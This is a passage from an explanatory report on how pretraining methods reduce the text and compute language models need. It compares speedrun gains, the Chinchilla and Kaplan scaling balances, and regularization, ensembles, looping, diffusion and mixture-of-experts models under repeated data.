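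The speedrun reduced compute by a factor of about 30, while Patel and Han found a factor of 3.7 for recipes, even though the speedrun's baseline used about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, close to their largest compute budget. The difference in tokens is even larger because Patel and Han adjusted model size to the budget, so the number of tokens fell only by about the square root of the reduction in compute.

Much of the difference in compute comes from the effort speedrun entrants put into tuning everything for a single model size, corpus and target loss. They could also change the batch size, which Patel and Han kept constant. OLMo 2's developers wanted a recipe that would work in much larger and longer runs, and they still used AdamW.

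The two comparisons also have different starting points. The speedrun's second record cut the time from 45 to 31.4 minutes just by adding rotary encoding and a better learning rate. Patel and Han tuned the learning rate of their old recipes before comparing them with new ones, so their results include little of this kind of gain. They also measured answers to test questions, whereas any change that lowers the loss on one corpus helps in the speedrun.

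Some evidence suggests that the speedrun's gains carry over to larger models but shrink somewhat. Jordan scaled the October 18, 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for an earlier replication. That is a 2.5-fold gain, compared with about 3.5-fold in the small contest at the time. Jordan concedes that some of the tricks are unlikely to work in much larger models, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network. Gundlach's post also reports slightly larger gains in smaller models.

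It is well established that better methods let a small model reach a modest loss with a tenth of the text. Patel and Han's factor of 1.9 is probably closer to the reduction from a general-purpose recipe over the same years.

### Less compute through more text

Gundlach and colleagues count the change from Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's as algorithmic progress in their reconstruction, though it altered only how developers divide a compute budget between model size and text. Kaplan and colleagues' results imply that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as many tokens. Under the Chinchilla formula, the developer should make the model 2.8 times as large and use 3.5 times as many tokens. Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' error to their small models, their treatment of vocabulary parameters and a fixed warm-up period at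 the start of each run.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate the effect by assuming the Chinchilla formula is correct and using it to find the loss that Kaplan's advice would produce. The table shows this calculation for 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about the compute used for GPT-3.

| Balance | Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 3 × 10^23 | 495 billion | 0.10 trillion | 2.07 |
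| Chinchilla, same compute | 3 × 10^23 | 24 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.96 |
| Chinchilla, same loss | 2.7 × 10^22 | 8.1 billion | 0.56 trillion | 2.07 |

With the same compute, the new balance of tokens to parameters uses about 20 times as much text, but this overstates the extra text needed because the model also ends up better. At equal loss, the new balance uses 11 times less compute and 5.6 times as much text, a token saving of 0.18. The usual conversion, which takes the square root of the compute gain, would give 3.3 times less text. It gets even the direction wrong here because only the ratio of tokens to parameters changed.

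The coefficients affect the size of the increase but not its direction. With the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the compute gain is 5.4-fold and the text grows 4.2-fold. At these budgets, the published formula recommends far more than the familiar 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who kept to 20 would reach Kaplan's loss with 0.32 trillion tokens, 3.2 times as many as under Kaplan's balance, and would still cut compute by a factor of 9.7. A developer short of text could therefore avoid much of the extra text by accepting a slightly smaller reduction in compute.

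Few developers followed Kaplan's advice exactly, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that the recipe behind many older models is unknown. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, a less lopsided balance than the one in the table. By the same formula, a developer could have matched GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute by training a 15-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens, almost four times as much text as GPT-3 used.

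Within the historical total, the switch from Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's also increased the text needed. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where Gundlach and colleagues credit the switch with a compute gain of 3.7, the formula gives 43 billion tokens for Kaplan's balance and 183 billion for Chinchilla's at the same loss. On their extrapolation, moving from an LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's balance would have cut the text needed by a factor of about 150, and switching to Chinchilla's balance would then have raised it by a factor of 4.2, which leaves the 36-fold saving.

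## Does architecture matter when text is fixed and compute is plentiful?

When text is scarce and compute is plentiful, architecture has mattered less than training method. Working with 100 million or 200 million tokens, researchers have cut the text needed by factors of about 4 to 13, mostly by repeating the text, keeping the model's weight values small and averaging the predictions of several models. Among changes to the architecture, running the same layers several times has the best evidence. Mixture-of-experts models do better than dense models when every token is new, but they fall behind somewhere between 16 and 32 passes over the same text unless their training includes stronger protection against memorization.

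### What changes when a model rereads its text

A model that sees each passage once can lower its loss only by learning patterns that recur elsewhere. If it sees the same passages again, it can also memorize them. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a dense transformer with 80 million parameters for 512 passes on about 3 million tokens. Its training loss fell below 0.01, which means it gave the correct token a probability of around 99%. On unseen text it did far worse than the same network trained for just as long on fresh text.

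The Chinchilla formula can't represent this, because more training always lowers its loss. Lovelace and colleagues added a fourth term in 2026, and Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, found that the result generally fits repeated-text runs better than the alternatives:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (U × R)^β + P × (R − 1)^δ × (N / U^γ)^κ

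Here U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of passes. The last term is a penalty for overfitting. It is zero for a single pass, which leaves the Chinchilla formula. It grows with the number of passes and the size of the model, so a larger model raises this term while lowering the second.

A developer with compute to spare wants any change that shrinks that penalty, however much compute it takes. The useful measure is how many tokens of distinct text the change saves, and its compute-equivalent gain matters little.

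### Strong weight decay and ensembles

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the training text to 200 million tokens from the web but set no limit on compute. They first tried repeating the text and enlarging the model, but this soon stopped helping. Even with the best number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The lowest loss with this approach was about 3.75.

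The first remedy was weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if training keeps reinforcing it. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed 3.2. With this stronger decay, loss fell steadily as models grew, toward a limit of 3.43.

The second was an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several copies of a model that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training text. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that text contains several clues to the next token, and each network learns to rely on different ones.

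| Recipe | Token saving in trained models | Token saving at the extrapolated limit | Loss at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 (one model, 1.4 billion parameters) | 2.29 | 3.43 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 (five models, 1.4 billion each) | 5.17 | 3.17 |

The reference recipe already repeats its text, so these savings are in addition to those from repetition. None of them came from architecture, because every model was a standard left-to-right transformer. On a logarithmic scale, weight decay with larger models accounts for about half of the 5.17-fold saving, and ensembles account for the rest.

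An ensemble takes more compute to run than a single model, but a single model can be trained to perform almost as well. Kim and colleagues generated text from an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original text. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained the ordinary way.

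### The NanoGPT Slowrun

The research company Q Labs runs a contest that reverses the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants get 100 million tokens of FineWeb and as much time and compute as they like, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. At launch, the contest's methods reduced the number of tokens needed by a factor of 2.4. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a factor of 10, using an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models with 18 billion parameters in total.

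*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) raised the figure to 12.9 in June. Its method gets many models from a few training runs by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate and saving a snapshot of the model at each low point. After a warm-up, each new snapshot also learns to imitate the one before it. A small amount of held-out text is used to set how much weight each snapshot gets in the final average.

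| Training on 100 million tokens | Loss | Token saving |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one pass | 3.802 | |
| One model, four passes | 3.365 | |
| Eight models, 32 passes each | 3.048 | about 10 |
| q0, 256 passes in total | 3.003 | about 12 |
| q0, 960 passes in total | 2.987 | about 12.9 |

These rows use essentially the same 1.8-billion-parameter network, so the fall in loss comes almost entirely from training. More than half of the fall comes from making four passes over the text instead of one, and nearly 40% from training longer and averaging eight models. Without the imitation step, the loss in the fourth row would be 3.028, and most of its improvement over the ordinary ensemble would be lost.

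The network is far from standard. It has SwiGLU, extra connections between early and late layers, and a block of 10 layers that each token passes through five times, so each token goes through 70 layers of computation in a 30-layer model. Some of the factor of 10 must come from these features, because the reference is a different model, built with the open-source training recipe nanochat, but the table can't show how much. The different reference also means that 12.9 can't be compared with Kim and colleagues' 5.17.

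Training for 256 passes takes at least 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule, more than 60,000 times what a compute-optimal model would use for a single pass over 100 million tokens.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

Kim and colleagues repeated their comparison on up to 1.6 billion tokens. The fitted curves for all their recipes had nearly equal exponents (0.23 to 0.24) and similar floors (1.89 to 1.96), which implies that the better recipes save a constant fraction of tokens at any scale. But each curve has three coefficients and was fitted to only four amounts of text, the largest of which is less than 1/6,000 of a 10-trillion-token corpus.

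Compute is the harder limit. The 1.4-billion-parameter models had 7 parameters for every token of text. At that ratio, 10 trillion tokens would require a 70-trillion-parameter model. Training each member of the ensemble for eight passes would take about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times the compute used for GPT-3.

Q Labs has extrapolated much further, starting from the work of Baron and colleagues, who trained models of up to 398 million parameters on 25 million to 400 million tokens. They found that the best weight decay rises by about 58% when the number of passes doubles and by 32% when the model size doubles, and falls by 45% when the amount of distinct text doubles. Earlier recipes had kept weight decay fixed. On 100 million tokens, a recipe of that kind reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10^19 FLOP and got worse with more compute. With adjusted settings and ensembles, the loss was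 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and under 3.20 at ten times that budget.

*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) applies the same law to 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 FLOP. The law gives a parameter count about 7,000 times that of Chinchilla's rule. The settings held up at 16 times the compute used to fit them, which is reassuring, but 10^29 FLOP is a billion times the 10^20 at which the paper reports results. It is believable that the best model would have many more parameters than Chinchilla's rule gives, but the figure of 7,000 is unreliable.

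The finding about weight decay is more useful for comparing architectures. If an experiment uses the same weight decay for every network, a design can look bad only because its model was badly tuned.

### Running the same layers several times

Only the looped layers of the Slowrun network have been tested directly. A looped transformer sends each token through the same block of layers repeatedly, which adds computation without adding parameters that the model could use to memorize the text.

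Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, trained models for ten passes on 100 million tokens, with up to 12 loops. They compared using extra compute for more loops with using it for a larger network whose weight decay was tuned at each size. The larger network needed 2.2 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Both designs were trained on the same text for the same number of passes, so this is a compute-equivalent gain, not a token saving. More loops also reduced overfitting, and the best number of loops rose with the compute budget. In single-pass training, sharing weights between loops was not enough to improve the compute exponent, which fits the idea that looping helps in multi-pass training by limiting memorization.

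Two other results suggest that looping may save text in larger runs. In *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters reached a given loss on fewer tokens when they looped. Two-loop models trained on 80 tokens per parameter used less compute than ordinary models trained on 160, although each token took more compute to process. Four loops could lower the loss further, but by less per operation.

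The other result comes from outside language. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) used snapshots and looping to train models on molecules, DNA and crystal structures. When components were removed one at a time from the molecule model, these two mattered most, and looping mattered more as the dataset grew. Looping might also help more on large text corpora, but strings of chemical symbols are very different from web pages.

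Loss may also understate the benefit. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found looped models can match or beat deeper ones at reasoning despite worse perplexity for the same compute.

### BabyLM

The BabyLM Challenge limits training text to roughly the amount of language a child hears. In *Call for Papers -- The BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues (2023) set up tracks with 10 million and 100 million words and invited new architectures, training objectives and ways of ordering the text. The first round drew over 30 entries. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text as a child and still do worse than children on many tests.

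The winning entries in 2023 built on LTG-BERT, a transformer with modified layers that learns to fill in hidden words using the context on both sides. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, is a single network trained both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word. Both successes involved the training objective as well as the network. The rules equalize only the text, so entrants may also differ in compute, model size and number of passes over it. The rankings therefore can't isolate the effect of architecture.

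In the controlled comparison by Yang and colleagues, transformers had a lower loss than LSTMs at both sizes. This is better evidence than the BabyLM results, which measure grammar and understanding instead of loss and carry over poorly to corpora 100,000 times larger.

### Diffusion models and the case against them

A masked diffusion model hides a random share of the tokens in a passage and learns to restore them from the context on both sides. A ten-token sentence has 1,023 possible sets of hidden tokens, so each pass can require new predictions, while a left-to-right model repeats the same ten predictions on every pass. The network can still be a transformer, so masked diffusion mainly changes the training objective.

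In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai and colleagues trained diffusion models and autoregressive (left-to-right) models repeatedly on the same limited text. The diffusion models gained more from the repetition and overtook the autoregressive models once compute passed a threshold. Both had the same distinct text, but the diffusion models used more compute to get ahead, which is fair if compute is plentiful.

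The main objection is that the left-to-right models lacked protection against overfitting. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to randomly hiding tokens, a form of dropout, rather than to diffusion itself. In its experiments, left-to-right models with dropout and weight decay did as well as diffusion models or better. Kim and colleagues also point out that the diffusion studies did not regularize aggressively. The objection is persuasive, given how much weight decay alone achieved in Kim and colleagues' own experiments.

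The comparison can also make masked diffusion models look worse than they are, because papers usually report an upper bound on their loss instead of the exact value. Even so, the evidence does not establish that they need fewer tokens than a well-regularized left-to-right model. A developer who rereads trillions of tokens only a few times may never reach the threshold at which diffusion took the lead.

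### Mixture-of-experts on repeated text

Jha and colleagues compared mixture-of-experts models with dense models that had the same number of active parameters and trained on the same total number of tokens, so both used about the same compute. The models had 80 million to 1 billion active parameters, and the largest mixture had 8.5 billion parameters in total. Each model processed about 20 tokens per active parameter, including repeats, so models that made more passes over their text trained on less distinct text.

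The mixture-of-experts models had lower loss than the dense models for up to 16 passes over the data, but higher loss at 32. For the smallest models, the crossover was therefore between 50 million and 100 million distinct tokens. About eight passes did little harm to dense models of that size, while four began to harm the mixtures. The pattern was much the same for web pages, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

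The number of stored parameters explains most of this. A dense model with 200 million parameters deteriorated at a rate between those of two mixtures that stored 158 million and 244 million, though each mixture had only 80 million active. Routing may add to the problem, because each expert trains repeatedly on much the same small part of the text. A tenth of the way through training, 60% of tokens already had the same top expert as at the previous checkpoint, and by the end over 95% did.

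Dropout and randomly blanking the experts' output for some tokens each undid most of the damage. With strong enough settings, mixture-of-experts models beat dense models even after 64 passes over the text, though no setting matched training on fresh text. Weight decay made no clear difference, but Jha and colleagues tried strengths only up to 0.4, far below the 3.2 that Kim and colleagues needed for their largest dense models.

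Li and colleagues tested larger models on much more text, using 65 billion to 114 billion distinct tokens for models with about 3 billion parameters and 68 billion for models with 7 billion parameters. Reusing the text hurt the mixture-of-experts models only slightly, and they still outperformed the dense models, although more than two passes over the text consistently hurt performance at the larger size. This fits Jha and colleagues' explanation, because Li and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same total number of parameters, leaving the mixtures no extra capacity for memorizing.

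Mixture-of-experts models would probably still be ahead after a few passes over a corpus of trillions of tokens. But in Jha and colleagues' experiments, larger and sparser models overfitted after fewer passes, so a mixture that stores hundreds of billions of parameters could lose its lead well before 16 passes.
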